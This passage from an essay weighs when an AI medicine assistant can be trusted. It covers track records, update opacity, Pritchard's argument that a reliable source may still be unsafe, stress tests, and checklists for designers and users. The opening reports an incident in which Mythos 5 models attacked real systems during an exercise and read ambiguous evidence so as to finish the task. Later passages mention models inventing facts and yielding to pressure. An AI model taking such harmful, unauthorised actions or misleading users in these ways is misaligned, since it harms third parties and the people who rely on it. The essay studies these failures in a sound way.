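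Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later said that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its conduct hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. A false belief may therefore explain part of the conduct, but the models also tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them finish the task.

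A similar mistake could affect the medicine assistant if its developers tested it on invented patients and accidentally left an instruction in the finished product saying that the user is not real. A good record with people it recognised as real would not show how it would treat the man under that instruction. Anthropic's checks before release had never covered an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and they did not reveal the risk of such serious misconduct.

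We can't tell from these incidents how often models behave this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found only four cases of such severity, but just 9.2 million of those records showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate, because most of the records lacked those signs. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

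### When the assistant changes

A record also applies only to a particular version of a system. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. That was an improvement, but a user who isn't told about an update cannot know whether it made the system better or worse.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses a problem that Hatherley had named earlier. Update opacity occurs when even expert users cannot say why a system answers the same question differently after an update. People learn from experience where a system is weak, and an update can make this knowledge outdated.

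Even an update that improves accuracy can therefore put a user at greater risk. Suppose the assistant makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and 18 of them concern two blood-pressure tablets with similar names. The man's daughter has noticed this and always checks those answers, so only two mistakes reach him. An update then cuts the mistakes to ten, but they all concern his blood thinner. His daughter still checks only the answers about the blood-pressure tablets, so all ten reach him.

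Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, and stopping updates would leave the assistant out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that companies track several properties of a system over time and set thresholds for each. A large enough deterioration would trigger a review. Smaller changes that affect how people should use the system would prompt a notice to the people concerned, in a form they could understand. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", so many changes that matter to users would not trigger one. In the United States, the regulator's framework for medical software lets developers specify in advance the changes they expect to make and how they will control them.

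### Whether a reliable source can still be unsafe

Pritchard thinks that even a very good record may not make something trustworthy. The outcome we rely on it for must be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. He calls it statistically reliable but not safe, and says that no one should trust it. He argues that parachutes have a reserve so that a jumper could not easily end up without one that opens.

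This example does not separate safety from reliability very well. A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is already far too unreliable by the break-even rule, because a failure kills the jumper. Adding a reserve that independently opens 99% of the time would cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, so it improves reliability as well as safety.

Pritchard's lottery example works better. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their ticket has lost is almost certain to be right. Pritchard says they still do not know that it has lost, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. They can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. The odds against winning may be longer than the odds against a misprint, so the difference is not that the newspaper is more likely to be right.

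He adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket just because of the odds. The break-even rule can also explain this, since tearing up the ticket gains almost nothing and might cost you the jackpot. So the example supports his view of knowledge more than his view of when to rely on something.

Pritchard argues that generative AI is reliable but unsafe, because it usually produces truths by imitating experts but can easily produce falsehoods. It sometimes invents facts, and even sources, and usually withdraws them when the user objects. A confused expert would have been trying to get the answer right, and a liar would probably have defended the lie. Pritchard concludes that the system has what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that it is not concerned with truth. If the man believes something only because the assistant said so, he does not know it, even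 if it is true. He can gain knowledge with the assistant's help if he also has independent support, for instance by checking the leaflet.

A model's readiness to withdraw a false claim is weak evidence of indifference. Sokol and colleagues found that models also give up true claims under pressure, so they may just be too ready to agree. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute invented facts to training and testing that reward guessing. But Pritchard's conclusion could hold without the charge of indifference, since a source that could easily be wrong is unsafe whatever the cause.

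Testers can use stress tests to look for this kind of fragility. They could misspell the name of a tablet, add a remark about the weather or mention that a neighbour recommends a double dose. An assistant whose advice changes when it should not resembles the flawed parachute, however good its record. If the advice stays right through hundreds of such changes, that is evidence of safety that a count of right answers would not provide. But testers can only try changes they think of. Pritchard points out that a model may describe one image correctly and fail on another that a person could not tell from the first. So stress tests are better at exposing unsafe systems than at proving a system safe.

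Independent checks can do more, because they work like the reserve parachute. If the assistant gets one answer in 100 wrong and a separate check against the prescription catches 49 of every 50 mistakes, only one answer in 5,000 will be wrong and go uncaught. A second language model trained on much the same text might share the first one's mistakes and catch only half of them, letting through one wrong answer in every 200. Pritchard's newspaper is safe because its staff take care over the results, and a company could surround the assistant with similar safeguards. The man might then gain knowledge by trusting the whole product, even if its language model alone were unsafe.

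Human experts do not always meet Pritchard's standard either. Durán and Pozzi describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her case does not show that psychiatrists in general are an unsafe source, because most patients could not easily have ended up with a fraud. A more ordinary example is a pharmacist who is so tired every evening that she nearly confuses two similar labels. Even if she gets 99.9% of prescriptions right, she could easily get one wrong, however sincerely she wants to be accurate. A colleague who checks her work makes the pharmacy safer, just as a check against the prescription makes the assistant safer.

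Pritchard is right that human and machine errors differ. A customer may notice that a pharmacist is tired and ask her to look again, whereas a model can make a surprising mistake without any sign of trouble. This is a good reason to check machines more carefully, but it does not show that they can never be safe.

The man also often has to act when, by Pritchard's standard, he doesn't know the advice is right. If the assistant tells him to take a late vitamin pill with lunch, he can reasonably do so, because a mistake would do him very little harm. For his blood thinner, he should check the advice independently, according to both Pritchard's argument and the break-even rule.

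### A procedure for designers

1. Define the task, the users and the conditions of use. With pharmacists, estimate B and L for each kind of question, and set the highest acceptable error rate at B/(B + L), or lower if users have a better source of advice.
2. Collect new test questions from real use, including unclear speech and wrong names for tablets. Decide how many to use before testing starts, and have pharmacists mark the answers.
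3. Compare the 95% upper bound, not just the observed error rate, with the limit. If there were no errors, the bound is about 3/n. Calculate it separately for each dangerous medicine.
4. Check the assistant's stated confidence against its results. Send the question to a pharmacist wherever the bound is above the limit.
5. Use stress tests to look for fragile answers, and add fixed safeguards against disasters that are too rare to count.
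6. Repeat the tests with new questions after every update, and tell users if they need to change what they check.

### A procedure for users without technical means

1. Ask what would happen if the answer were wrong. If the worst result is a wasted vitamin pill, following the advice is reasonable. If it could put you in hospital, check first.
2. Ask your pharmacist in advance what to do if you miss a dose of each important medicine. Keep the written answers beside the assistant, and ring the pharmacist if the two disagree.
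3. Ask the company how many questions like yours independent experts have checked, and how many answers were wrong. If it cannot tell you, treat the assistant as untested.
4. Do not count a kind voice, a long explanation or the words "I'm sure" as evidence that the answer is right.
5. After an update, or if the assistant starts to behave differently, ask it some questions from your pharmacist's list again.
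6. Report mistakes to the company, even if they did you no harm.
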